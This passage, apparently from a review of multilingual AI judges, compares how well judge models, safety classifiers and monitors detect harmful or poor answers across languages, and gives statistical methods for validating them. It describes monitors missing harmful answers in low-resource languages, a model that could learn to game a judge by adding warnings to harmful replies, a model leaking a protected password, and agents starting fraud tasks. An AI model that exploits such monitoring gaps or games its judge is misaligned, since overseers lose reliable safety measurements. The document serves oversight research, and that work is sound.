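| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Agreement among the speakers | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Hercule came closest to the native speakers' judgments in three of the four languages, despite being far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Its lead in Bengali could easily be chance, because the comparison used only 100 answers. All the judges did badly in Bengali. Disagreement among the Bengali speakers doesn't explain this, because the Hindi speakers agreed with each other no better.

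A reference answer usually lowered the accuracy of the untrained judges that Chang and colleagues tested, so Hercule's training may be what allows it to benefit from one. An English reference can show which facts a Telugu answer should contain, but not whether the Telugu sounds natural. Hercule was also trained only to score single answers. When Pombal and colleagues tested it on *MM-Eval*, which requires choosing between two answers, it was right 49 percent of the time.

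### When the task differs from the training data

Zubiaga and colleagues measured how much this narrowness weakens judges. Besides the small judges described earlier, they trained two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque. The training examples were translated and covered English, Spanish and Basque. They then tested the judges on the 500 answers from the Hercule study, which were created in much the same way as the training data, and on the 2,000 human-scored answers. The table gives the judges' correlations with the gold scores.

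| Judge | Similar to training data: Spanish | Basque | Human-scored answers: Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, trained | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, untrained | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

On material like its training data, the small judge matched GPT-5.2 in Spanish and beat it in Basque. The small judge's figures are lower in a second set of results in the same paper, at 0.72 in Spanish and 0.74 in Basque, so only the Basque lead holds in both sets. On the human-scored answers, its correlation in Basque was about half GPT-5.2's.

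Training made the large Latxa model worse on the human-scored answers. It gave more 5s after each round of training and got worse at judging factual accuracy and logic. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that small models lack the knowledge to judge without training, while large ones already judge fairly well and training mainly leads them to overrate answers. A developer with a large model and no examples from the task is probably better off not training it.

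In the same study, a small Basque judge made by training Latxa on English examples reached a correlation of 0.76, and one made by training an ordinary Llama model on Basque examples reached 0.72. Training on English, Spanish and Basque together raised the correlation in Basque (from 0.72 to 0.77, averaged over the small models) and slightly in Spanish, but lowered it in English from 0.84 to 0.79. All these figures come from test material that resembles the training data.

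### Checklists written before judging

In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) used checklists to improve a judge without training it. If a user asks in Swahili for three ways to store maize without chemicals, a checklist for the answer might include how many methods it gives and whether any involves a pesticide.

The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, first outlines the request and the answer separately in English. Google Translate then translates the full request and answer into English. The model writes one checklist from the translated request and the outline of the answer, and another from the translated answer and the outline of the request. Finally, it reads the original texts alongside the checklists, works through the items it considers most important and gives a verdict. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning problems in *MM-Eval*.

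| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | M-Prometheus 7B | Qwen2.5-7B with checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67% | 60% | 77% |
| Swahili | 61% | 72% | 78% |
| Bengali | 60% | 61% | 75% |
| Telugu | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Average of 11 languages | 64% | 62% | 77% |

The gains in Swahili and Bengali are large. M-Prometheus also improved in Swahili, although it had no Swahili training data. On ordinary chat in seven languages, all with plenty of data except perhaps Catalan, checklists raised average accuracy only from 72 to 75 percent, and accuracy in German fell from 75 to 60 percent.

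Mohammadkhani and Beigy took the figures for the other judges from the M-Prometheus paper, so differences in setup may account for part of the gain. Their results also don't separate the effect of the checklists from that of the translations used to write them. If most of the gain comes from the English text, a plain translate-then-judge prompt might do about as well.

### Training a judge to ignore signs of translation

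The Zhang and colleagues who studied translationese built a training method, DIBJudge, around the two signals they suspected of misleading judges: closeness to English inside the model and predictability from an English translation. The method gives the model two branches. One passes information to the judge, and the other learns to represent the suspect signals. Training minimizes a sum of four penalties:

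total = wrong verdicts + β × information passed to the judge + γ × suspect signals missed by the second branch + λ × overlap between the branches

The weights β, γ and λ set how much each penalty counts. The overlap penalty pushes the suspect signals out of the judging branch, and the finished judge doesn't use the second branch.

Zhang and colleagues trained DIBJudge from Qwen3 models on the same data as mR3, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 without this extra training scored 82.2 percent on *MM-Eval*, mR3 85.3 percent and DIBJudge 87.5 percent. DIBJudge's training method also reduced bias severity more than ordinary training did, by an average of 80 percent on reading tests, 56 percent on open questions and 75 percent on news summaries, with the largest improvements in low-resource languages.

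The higher accuracy is easier to interpret than the lower bias, because the bias test seems largely to measure how well a judge spots errors. DIBJudge also favored long answers less than the ordinarily trained judge did, although its training didn't target length. The correlation between length and score was 0.31 for DIBJudge and 0.55 for the other judge. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that DIBJudge learned to ignore superficial features in general, but it could also just be a better judge.

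### Majority votes

Fu and Liu took the majority verdict of Aya Expanse, Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5. The table gives the kappa across languages for correct/incorrect verdicts.

| Dataset | Worst member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD (reading questions) | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| WMT23 (translations) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| XDailyDialog (dialogue) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
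| WikiLingua (summaries) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Fu and Liu compare the vote only with its worst member, reasoning that a developer may not know which judge is least reliable. The vote was more consistent than its best member on two of the five datasets when the judges gave correct/incorrect verdicts, and on none when they gave grades from 1 to 5. Using Qwen-2.5 alone for everything would have cost about a third as much, with an average kappa of 0.27 on correct/incorrect verdicts and 0.21 on grades, compared with 0.29 and 0.20 for the vote. Fu and Liu don't report the vote's accuracy, so it may be more consistent without being more accurate.

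Voting works by outnumbering mistakes that only one judge makes. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. If all three misjudge the same 10 percent of answers and make their other errors independently, each is still right 80 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 87 percent of the time. Adding more judges that misjudge those same answers could not raise this above 90 percent. If the three share all their errors, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

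Judges are likely to share errors in weak languages because they learn from much the same web text. If none of three judges has learned that "mambo" is too casual a greeting for a Tanzanian grandmother, all three will approve it, and a developer may take their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. When judges are right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy even if their errors are independent. If three such judges are each right 45 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right about 43 percent of the time.

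### Which gains have speakers of the language checked?

The table shows what each remedy's verdicts were compared with, and in which languages people had rated the text itself.

| Remedy | Standard used in the tests | Languages with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus | Benchmark labels, human ratings of literary translations | English, German, Chinese |
| mR3 | Benchmark labels, human preferences | Indonesian |
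| Hercule | Intended scores, native speakers' scores | Bengali, Hindi, Telugu, Urdu |
| Training on Spanish and Basque | Intended scores, human scores carried over from English | English |
| Checklists | Benchmark labels, human ratings of literary translations | English, German, Chinese |
| DIBJudge | Benchmark labels, human text against machine text | None |
| Majority vote | Reference answers, all counted as correct | None |

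Only Hercule's verdicts have been checked against those of native speakers in several languages where judges tend to be weak. The Swahili gains from checklists were measured on reasoning problems, so they don't show that the judge would detect clumsy Swahili.

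## What do uneven judges mean for the oversight of models used worldwide?

Developers use AI judges to guide a model's training, test its safety before release and monitor its answers afterwards. Websites and researchers also use them to rank models publicly. If a judge misses more errors in Telugu than in English, all four uses become less trustworthy for Telugu speakers, but the harm from a missed error depends on the use.

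| Use | What the judge does | Cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Scores answers so that high-scoring kinds become more likely | The model learns to give more answers like the bad one |
| Safety testing before release | Estimates how often answers are harmful | The developer releases a model that is less safe in that language than its tests suggest |
| Monitoring in use | Blocks answers or alerts a person | The harmful answer reaches a user, and nobody counts it |
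| Public rankings | Compares models | People choose a model that serves their language badly |

An error that a judge misses during monitoring usually affects one conversation, but one missed during training can affect many later conversations, because training then uses the bad answer as a good example. A wrong ranking is probably the easiest mistake to discover, since anyone who speaks the language can try the models. But a hospital administrator choosing a chatbot for patients whose language she doesn't speak may have only the ranking to rely on.

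False alarms have costs too. In monitoring, users lose harmless answers, and in training, the model may learn to refuse ordinary requests.

### How identical reports can hide different amounts of harm

Suppose a safety judge flags 10 percent of a chatbot's answers in English and 10 percent in another language. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) In both languages, it wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless answers, which is its false alarm rate. Its detection rate, the share of harmful answers it catches, is 90 percent in English but only 50 percent in the other language. If *h* is the true share of harmful answers, then:

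share flagged = h × detection rate + (1 − h) × false alarm rate

Solving for *h* gives:

h = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For English, this is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9 percent. For the other language, it is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 11.1 percent. The table shows what this means for 10,000 answers in each language.

| | English | Other language |
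|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 588 | 1,111 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 529 | 556 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 471 | 444 |
| Total flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers missed | 59 | 555 |

The chatbot gives nearly twice as many harmful answers in the other language, and the judge misses more than nine times as many, but a report of the flagged totals would show no difference.

Reviewers who checked only the flagged answers would miss the problem. They would find that 53 percent of the flagged English answers were harmful and 56 percent of those in the other language, so the judge would look slightly better outside English. The problem shows up only among the answers the judge passed, where 0.7 percent of the English answers are harmful, compared with 6.2 percent of those in the other language.

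A developer can use the formula to correct a report only if it has measured the detection rate in that language. If the rate were 40 percent instead of 50, the same 10 percent flag rate would mean that 14.3 percent of answers were harmful. Flags carry less information about harm as the detection rate approaches the false alarm rate, and none when the two are equal.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

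*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests comparing an AI judge with human reviewers on this kind of task. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom had run the tests by February 2025, as part of an international network of AI safety institutes.

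Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, along with prompts designed to make them ignore their instructions (jailbreaking). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third model, which the report doesn't name, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers then labeled the same answers.

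| Language | Share of labels on which judge and reviewers differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 19% |
| Telugu | 15% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 11% |
| Farsi | 9% |
| French | 8% |
| Korean | 7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

These rates are hard to interpret because they seem to mix the two kinds of label. In French, the judge and the reviewers agreed 97 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and most of their disagreements were about whether it counted as a refusal.

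The Japanese results are more informative, because the Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts per model. These exclude the jailbreaking prompts.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reviewers found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable answers that the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable answers that reviewers counted as refusals | 152 | 224 |
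| Of these, recognized as refusals by the judge | 67 (44%) | 150 (67%) |

The judge's detection rates were therefore close to or below the 50 percent in the invented example. A report based on the judge alone would have listed 10 percent of Model 1's answers as unacceptable, whereas the reviewers found 20 percent unacceptable.

The correction formula can also give a wrong estimate when the detection rate comes from a different model. Someone who measured the rate on Model 1 and applied it to Model 2's 11 flagged answers would estimate that Model 2 gave about 22 unacceptable answers, but the reviewers found 30. With so few answers, the difference in detection rates could be due to chance. Still, a judge may catch a larger share of one model's faults than another's, even in the same language.

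### Warnings and polite refusals

The judge and the reviewers disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

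This mistake makes a model look safer than it is in release testing. It could do more damage in training, because a model whose answers are scored by such a judge could learn to earn good scores for harmful replies just by adding a warning.

Some errors were simpler. A French prompt told a model not to reveal the password "Delta012" and later asked for it. The model replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could say that it wasn't "Delta012". The judge decided that the password was safe, even though the reply contained it.

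A judge can also miss a refusal because it is phrased politely. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. The Farsi reviewer reported that the judge recognized refusals only at the start of an answer, while Farsi answers often explained first and refused later. A developer who compared refusal rates using this judge could wrongly conclude that a model refuses less often in Farsi.

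The right verdict could also depend on the country. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewer worked in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work expired in 2016, so the request no longer tested for piracy there.

### How far to trust the comparison

The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Across the two models, the Japanese reviewers overruled none of the judge's 52 "unacceptable" verdicts, which puts its measured false alarm rate at zero. They weren't simply following the judge, since they overruled it on 59 answers it had accepted, but its actual false alarm rate may be higher.

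Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly on several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu had only one reviewer each.

Models didn't always answer in the language of the prompt, either. According to the Japanese team, 62 percent of outputs in the Japanese test on the 400 prompts were in English. One model answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English. The high rates for Japanese and Telugu therefore measure how well the judge handled conversations that began in those languages, which is still what a developer monitoring a chatbot needs to know, but not how well it reads the languages.

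Vij and colleagues conclude that an AI judge is useful as a baseline but that human oversight remains necessary. Their judge is now old, and a current model might do much better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, still cites the exercise's results when discussing tests for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks. The exercise didn't test the judge on answers about such weapons, so its error rates may not apply to them.

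### Judging what agents do

The same network later tested agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, each translated from English into eight languages. The tools were simulated. Two judges read the full record of what each agent did and decided whether it had acted safely.

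The larger judge differed from the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller one, which officially supports only English, differed on 23 to 41 percent. Differences were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili had been among the languages with the fewest differences in the chatbot exercise, so a judge's record on one kind of task is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

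The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, the agent began the harmful work and then stopped to ask a question. Reviewers failed these agents for doing part of the work, but some judges passed them because the work was unfinished.

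Part of the increase over the chatbot exercise could come from a better method. This time, the organizers kept the judges' verdicts out of the reviewers' main worksheet, which made reviewers less likely to copy them. The tasks and judges also differed, so the two sets of figures can't show how much harder agents are to judge.

A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between agents. In a separate experiment, the Korean team found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones, but one large model did worse than its smaller version on the fraud tasks. Seah and colleagues suggest that the judges may have mislabeled some of the smaller model's failures as passes. If so, a developer who trusted the scores would choose the less safe model.

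### Safety classifiers in several languages

Many developers monitor with a safety classifier instead of a general model, and the classifier is usually small enough to check every message. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares several classifiers on XSafety, a multilingual set of safety test prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 caught, and the F1 scores of classifiers from Meta and IBM.

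| Language | Nemotron V2, harmful requests caught | Llama Guard 4 12B, F1 | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 24% | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| French | 20% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| German | 18% | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 14% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Hindi | 13% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Japanese | 11% | 0.37 | 0.64 |

All of these languages have plenty of text, yet Nemotron caught six times as many harmful requests in English as in Japanese. Granite Guardian's performance dropped far less outside English, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

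As in the invented example, a developer who checked only the flagged requests would have missed the problem. Nemotron's published scores imply that about 81 percent of the English requests it flagged were harmful, compared with nearly 100 percent in every other language, so it would have seemed to work better outside English.

The loss also depends on the material. On a different test set, where Nemotron classified models' answers instead of users' requests, its F1 was 0.96 in English and 0.79 to 0.90 in the other languages.

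A low false alarm rate can be misleading, because a classifier that flags nothing has no false alarms. *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual classifiers, therefore highlights false alarm rates only for classifiers that catch at least half of the unsafe content.

Some developers now test a classifier in languages other than English while they are still training it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses PolyGuardPrompts for this, a set of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. If a new version misses less in English but raises more false alarms on this set, the developers take this as a sign that the classifier flags too readily, and they change the training data.

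Testing each language matters even more for classifiers trained on only a few. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains its classifier on translated examples in 13 of them, all with plenty of data. The classifier needs no training data in the other 87, but its performance in those languages depends on how well its training carries over.

General models can also serve as safety judges. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to label answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual people checked 3,000 of the answers, or 5 percent. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by kappa, averaged 0.64 across harm categories and 0.63 across languages.

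The paper suggests that many of the disagreements were borderline cases. But giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised kappa only to 0.67, so most of the disagreement remained. An average over languages also can't show whether the judge did badly in any one of them.

### What developers report

Average scores in safety reports and public rankings can hide a model's failure in one language. Suppose one model scores 85 in each of ten languages, while another scores 91 in nine and 40 in the tenth. The second model would rank first, with an average of 85.9, despite its poor score in the tenth language. Even separate scores for each language would hide the failure if the judge were too lenient in that language, as GPT-4 was with Gemma 7B's Telugu answers.

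Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* and found that the gap between research on English and on other languages was growing. They also criticize averages that hide results for the worst-performing language.

The survey also covers developers' published system reports for 24 top-ranked models. Twenty of the models were widely multilingual, but only five reports described both safety training and red-teaming in several languages. These counts are from May 2025, and developers may have disclosed more since then.

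To trust test results that rely on an AI judge, a reader needs to know which languages were tested and whether people who speak each language checked the judge's verdicts.

### Does a judge's lean pass into the next model?

In the study of American and Chinese images described earlier, judges' scores were closer to one group's ratings than to the other's. Lee and colleagues argue that such a bias can spread. Developers use judges' verdicts to train new models and build benchmarks, so a judge's cultural bias could become part of the standard for later models. If one of those models then serves as a judge, the bias could grow with each round of judging and training.

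An invented calculation shows how. Suppose a model writes a religious condolence message 30 percent of the time and a secular one 70 percent of the time. A judge compares random pairs of its messages and picks the religious one in 40 percent of mixed pairs. If the next model copies the winners exactly, the share *p* of religious messages becomes:

new p = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.4

After one round, the share falls from 30 to 25.8 percent, and after five rounds to about 13 percent. A slight preference in the judge is enough to cause this decline, even if it never rejects religious messages outright.

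Several things could weaken the effect. If a judge raises the scores of all answers in one language equally, it won't change which of those answers wins. Human ratings may counteract the judge's preference, and the judge can't favor one kind of message over another if the model writes only one kind. This last case is not very reassuring, however, because nearly all the replies in the survey of 15,000 people already leaned toward secular values.

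This argument hasn't been tested directly. Lee and colleagues measured the cultural lean in judges, but not whether a model trained on those judges' verdicts acquires it. Training on the mR3 judge's verdicts did improve another model's exam results, so what a judge rewards can affect the abilities of models trained on its verdicts. To test whether a judge also passes on its cultural lean, researchers could train two copies of a model with judges that differ only in their lean, then ask local people to compare the results.

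There is also some evidence that training works less well in languages where the signal is likely to be weak. *The Language Barrier* (2024) trained models on human preference data translated into several languages. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, but training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. A weak reward model could explain this, but so could the trained model's poor ability in those languages.

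*MPO* (2025) examined how strongly three models favored the preferred answer in pairs of answers about safety. Their preference was much weaker in lower-resource languages and partly matched how safely they behaved there. This suggests that a developer who uses a model to judge its own answers would get a weaker signal in the languages where the model most needs correction. The result doesn't show that a separate judge's errors caused the unsafe behavior, because it covers only the models' own preferences.

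### When the alternative is no review

Doğruöz and colleagues note that automatic judges are most tempting where expert reviewers are scarce, but also tend to be less reliable there. A developer might still argue that an imperfect judge is better than nothing.

The Japanese results partly support this reply. The judge flagged 41 of Model 1's 400 answers, and reviewers found all 41 unacceptable. Someone who read 41 answers at random would expect to find about eight unacceptable ones, so screening with the judge would let scarce reviewers find roughly five times as many in the same time. The Japanese team calls the judge promising for this kind of screening.

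Of the 359 answers the judge passed, 40 were unacceptable, or about one in nine. The judge was good at choosing which answers a person should read first, but it could not reliably show that the answers it passed were safe.

The reply is therefore strongest for monitoring. A filter that blocks half of the harmful answers and few harmless ones protects users better than no filter. The reply is weaker for a release decision, where a reassuring but wrong figure can be worse than no figure, because without one it is at least clear that nobody checked. Doğruöz and colleagues warn that researchers tend to trust AI judges too much, even though safety work demands especially high reliability. Only four of the 33 papers in their survey used judges to assess safety or toxicity.

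The Canadian team that wrote up the Telugu results of the joint exercise points out that a model could say it doesn't understand the language. This offers an alternative to both relying on a weak judge and doing without review. The team considers it the most appropriate reply to most of the Telugu prompts if nobody has tested the model rigorously in Telugu. Such a reply would leave some people without a chatbot in their own language, but developers could limit it to medical, legal and other high-risk questions until speakers of the language have checked the answers.

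## How should a judge be checked before it is used in a new language?

Fewer than half of the multilingual studies surveyed by Doğruöz and colleagues checked their AI judge in every language they used it in. The table sorts the 33 papers using the survey's notes on each one.

| How the paper checked its judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people or gold labels, in every language covered | 15 |
| Against people or gold labels, in some of the languages | 3 |
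| Against people or gold labels, in English only | 2 |
| Against people or gold labels, languages not stated | 3 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

These counts don't support the survey's conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English. A bigger problem is the eight papers with no check, three of which used judges on low-resource languages. One of them used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual ability.

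Ten of the 33 papers used only GPT models as judges. This is riskier in languages that few models handle well, because the same model is more likely to both write the text and judge it.

Doğruöz and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology as it stood on November 14, 2025. A search for terms such as "LLM" and "judge" gave 650 results. Adding terms such as "multilingual" and "low-resource" cut this to 49, and reading those left 33 that used a model to evaluate text. The search would miss a paper that mentions Swahili but none of the general terms, and any paper published elsewhere or later. Because nobody screened the 650 by hand, 49 out of 650, or about 7.5 percent, is a fairer comparison than 33 out of 650.

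The survey recommends validating the judge in each language, keeping people involved, using an older metric where it works equally well, and considering culture and subject matter as well as language. Its checklist also includes using several judge models and estimating confidence for each language. The survey doesn't specify how many answers to check or how much agreement is enough.

### Choosing the raters and the answers

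The raters should be native speakers who resemble the people the system will serve, since the choice of raters can change which verdict counts as right. A Moroccan rater, for example, may not notice that a reply meant for users in Cairo is in the wrong kind of Arabic. The developer should record each rater's dialect, region and expertise, and how they were recruited.

The answers used to test a judge should be a random sample of what the system actually produces. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers random sampling essential and warns against testing a judge on answers used to improve its prompt. Even rewording the prompt after a glance at a few disagreements makes those answers unsuitable for the test.

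However, a random sample may contain very few bad answers, and a judge can then agree with people on most of the sample while missing most of the bad answers. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find the faulty items in BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence of each pair should be grammatical. The models agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95 percent of the pairs, compared with 87 percent for a single person. But they found only 9 to 20 percent of the faulty pairs, while one person found 47 percent. Only 5.5 percent of the pairs were faulty, so a model that approved every pair would have agreed with the majority about 94.5 percent of the time.

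At that rate, 200 answers would include about 11 bad ones. If the judge caught six of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 28 to 79 percent. A developer therefore also needs a set of answers that raters have confirmed as bad, and should report the judge's results on that set separately.

### Comparing the raters with one another first

If native speakers can't agree on which answers are good, a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret. At least two people, and preferably three, should therefore rate each answer. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), a study of English and Russian, measured how well its raters agreed before comparing the judge with them. Three experts rated each answer to 150 questions, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.755. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.716 with theirs. Separate figures for Russian would be more useful to someone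 planning to use the judge in Russian.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a formal test. The test draws three human ratings for each answer, replaces one with the judge's rating and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the answers. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10 percent. For example, if the raters' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. A 10 percent increase would bring disagreement to 0.44, so alpha has to stay above 0.56.

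Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of five prompts for each judge. The test compares the judge with a typical member of the whole pool of raters, so a judge could pass on English and Swahili together while doing badly in Swahili. Running the test separately for each language avoids this.

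Researchers differ on how much the raters must agree before the comparison is worthwhile. Omar and colleagues accept an alpha of 0.2, since even weak agreement shows that the raters share some standard. Arawjo recommends an AI judge only if people would reach "substantial" agreement, usually a kappa above 0.6, and otherwise advises labeling everything by hand. The lower limit makes sense for matters of taste. For grammar or facts, an alpha of 0.2 more likely means that the rubric is unclear, and the developer should fix it before testing any judge.

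The judge should also be checked separately on each criterion. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. An average would be a poor guide to agreement on most of those criteria.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the judge agrees with the raters on 80 percent of 200 answers. The 95 percent margin of error is:

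1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

The true rate is therefore probably between 74.5 and 85.5 percent. Showing that a judge is worse in one language than in another takes many more answers. To tell 85 percent from 80 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each language needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 900 answers

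The table applies the same formulas to other sample sizes.

| Answers per language | Margin of error at 80% agreement | Drop from 85% that a comparison would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| 900 | 2.6 points | 5 points |

Testing the judge on the same answers in both languages reduces the number of answers needed to detect a difference in accuracy. If the judge is right only in English on 10 percent of them and right only in the other language on 5 percent, about 470 answers are enough to detect the 5-point difference. But one set has to be a translation, so the translator's mistakes count against the judge.

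Checking a judge on fifty answers can show that it is bad, but is not enough to confirm that it is good. For small samples of yes/no verdicts, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which is more accurate than the simple margin above. A judge that is right on 25 of 50 answers has an interval of 37 to 63 percent, clearly below a target of 80 percent. One that is right on 40 has an interval of 67 to 89 percent, so it could be good or mediocre. If the raters add comments, fifty answers can also reveal a recurring fault in the judge, such as never objecting to an overly familiar tone.

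Some published minimums are lower because they are for testing whether a judge can stand in for a typical rater, which doesn't require knowing its accuracy to within a few points. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a forerunner of AltRA-Test, requires at least 30 items. Most judges that passed with its looser margin needed fewer than 100 items, while those that passed with its stricter margin typically needed 100 to 150. Omar and colleagues also found that about 100 items often suffice for this kind of test.

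### Checking the scale and the order

The developer should compare average scores as well as rankings, because a test of rankings can't detect whether a judge scores answers higher in one language than in another. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues applied the same cutoff in every language, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23 percent of answers in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian. Its rankings differed less, with the better answer picked in 93 percent of the English pairs and 87 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

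The direction of the shift isn't predictable either. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found higher scores in languages with less data, but Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found lower scores.

Even 50 answers can reveal a large shift in a judge's scores. If the differences between the judge's scores and the raters' have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, the average difference has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 1/√50, or about 0.28 points. A sample of this size would therefore usually detect a judge that scores half a point too high.

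Correcting a shift of this kind also takes fairly few human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese school essays. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Comparing a judge's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that such a correction can remove.

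Another possible correction is to set a separate cutoff for each language, but that depends on detecting the language correctly. Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, and a standard language detector labeled 44 percent of the mixtures as English. The share that Skywork accepted rose from the intended 50 percent to 75 percent.

For pairwise judging, the developer should also run each comparison with the two answers in both orders. This swap test needs no raters, so it can cover thousands of answers. *BabelJudge* proposes that a judge score at least 0.65 on its reliability measure before it is used. Its test judge fell short of that in Swahili. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, and there is no evidence that judges above it are safe to use. The developer can reject a judge for failing a swap test but shouldn't approve one just for passing, because consistent verdicts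 can still be wrong.

### Repeating the check when the model changes

A new version of the same judge can behave very differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of them the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. If a developer had used the scores to select the best 30 percent, switching from version 3.1 to 3.2 would have replaced 59 percent of the selection.

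Zhang and Yang suggest keeping a fixed set of items and scoring it with a new version of the judge model before using that version for anything important. About 200 calls can show what has changed.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Scores moved up or down, but the order stayed the same | Adjust the scores |
| The order changed | Score the old material again |
| Nearly everything gets the same score | Don't use the new version for this task |

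Mistral-Small 3.2 scored computer code without this problem, so a check on one task doesn't cover another, and a check in English may not cover Swahili.

A smaller set can detect many changes because both versions of the judge score the same items, which cancels out differences between the items. All five version changes in Sunkavalli's study shifted scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of them. Detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100 essays. The evidence on version changes comes only from English and Portuguese, which both have plenty of data.

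### When another method is better

Before using a judge, a developer should see whether a cheaper method would work. A simple program can check an answer's length or alphabet, and exact matching can grade a multiple-choice test.

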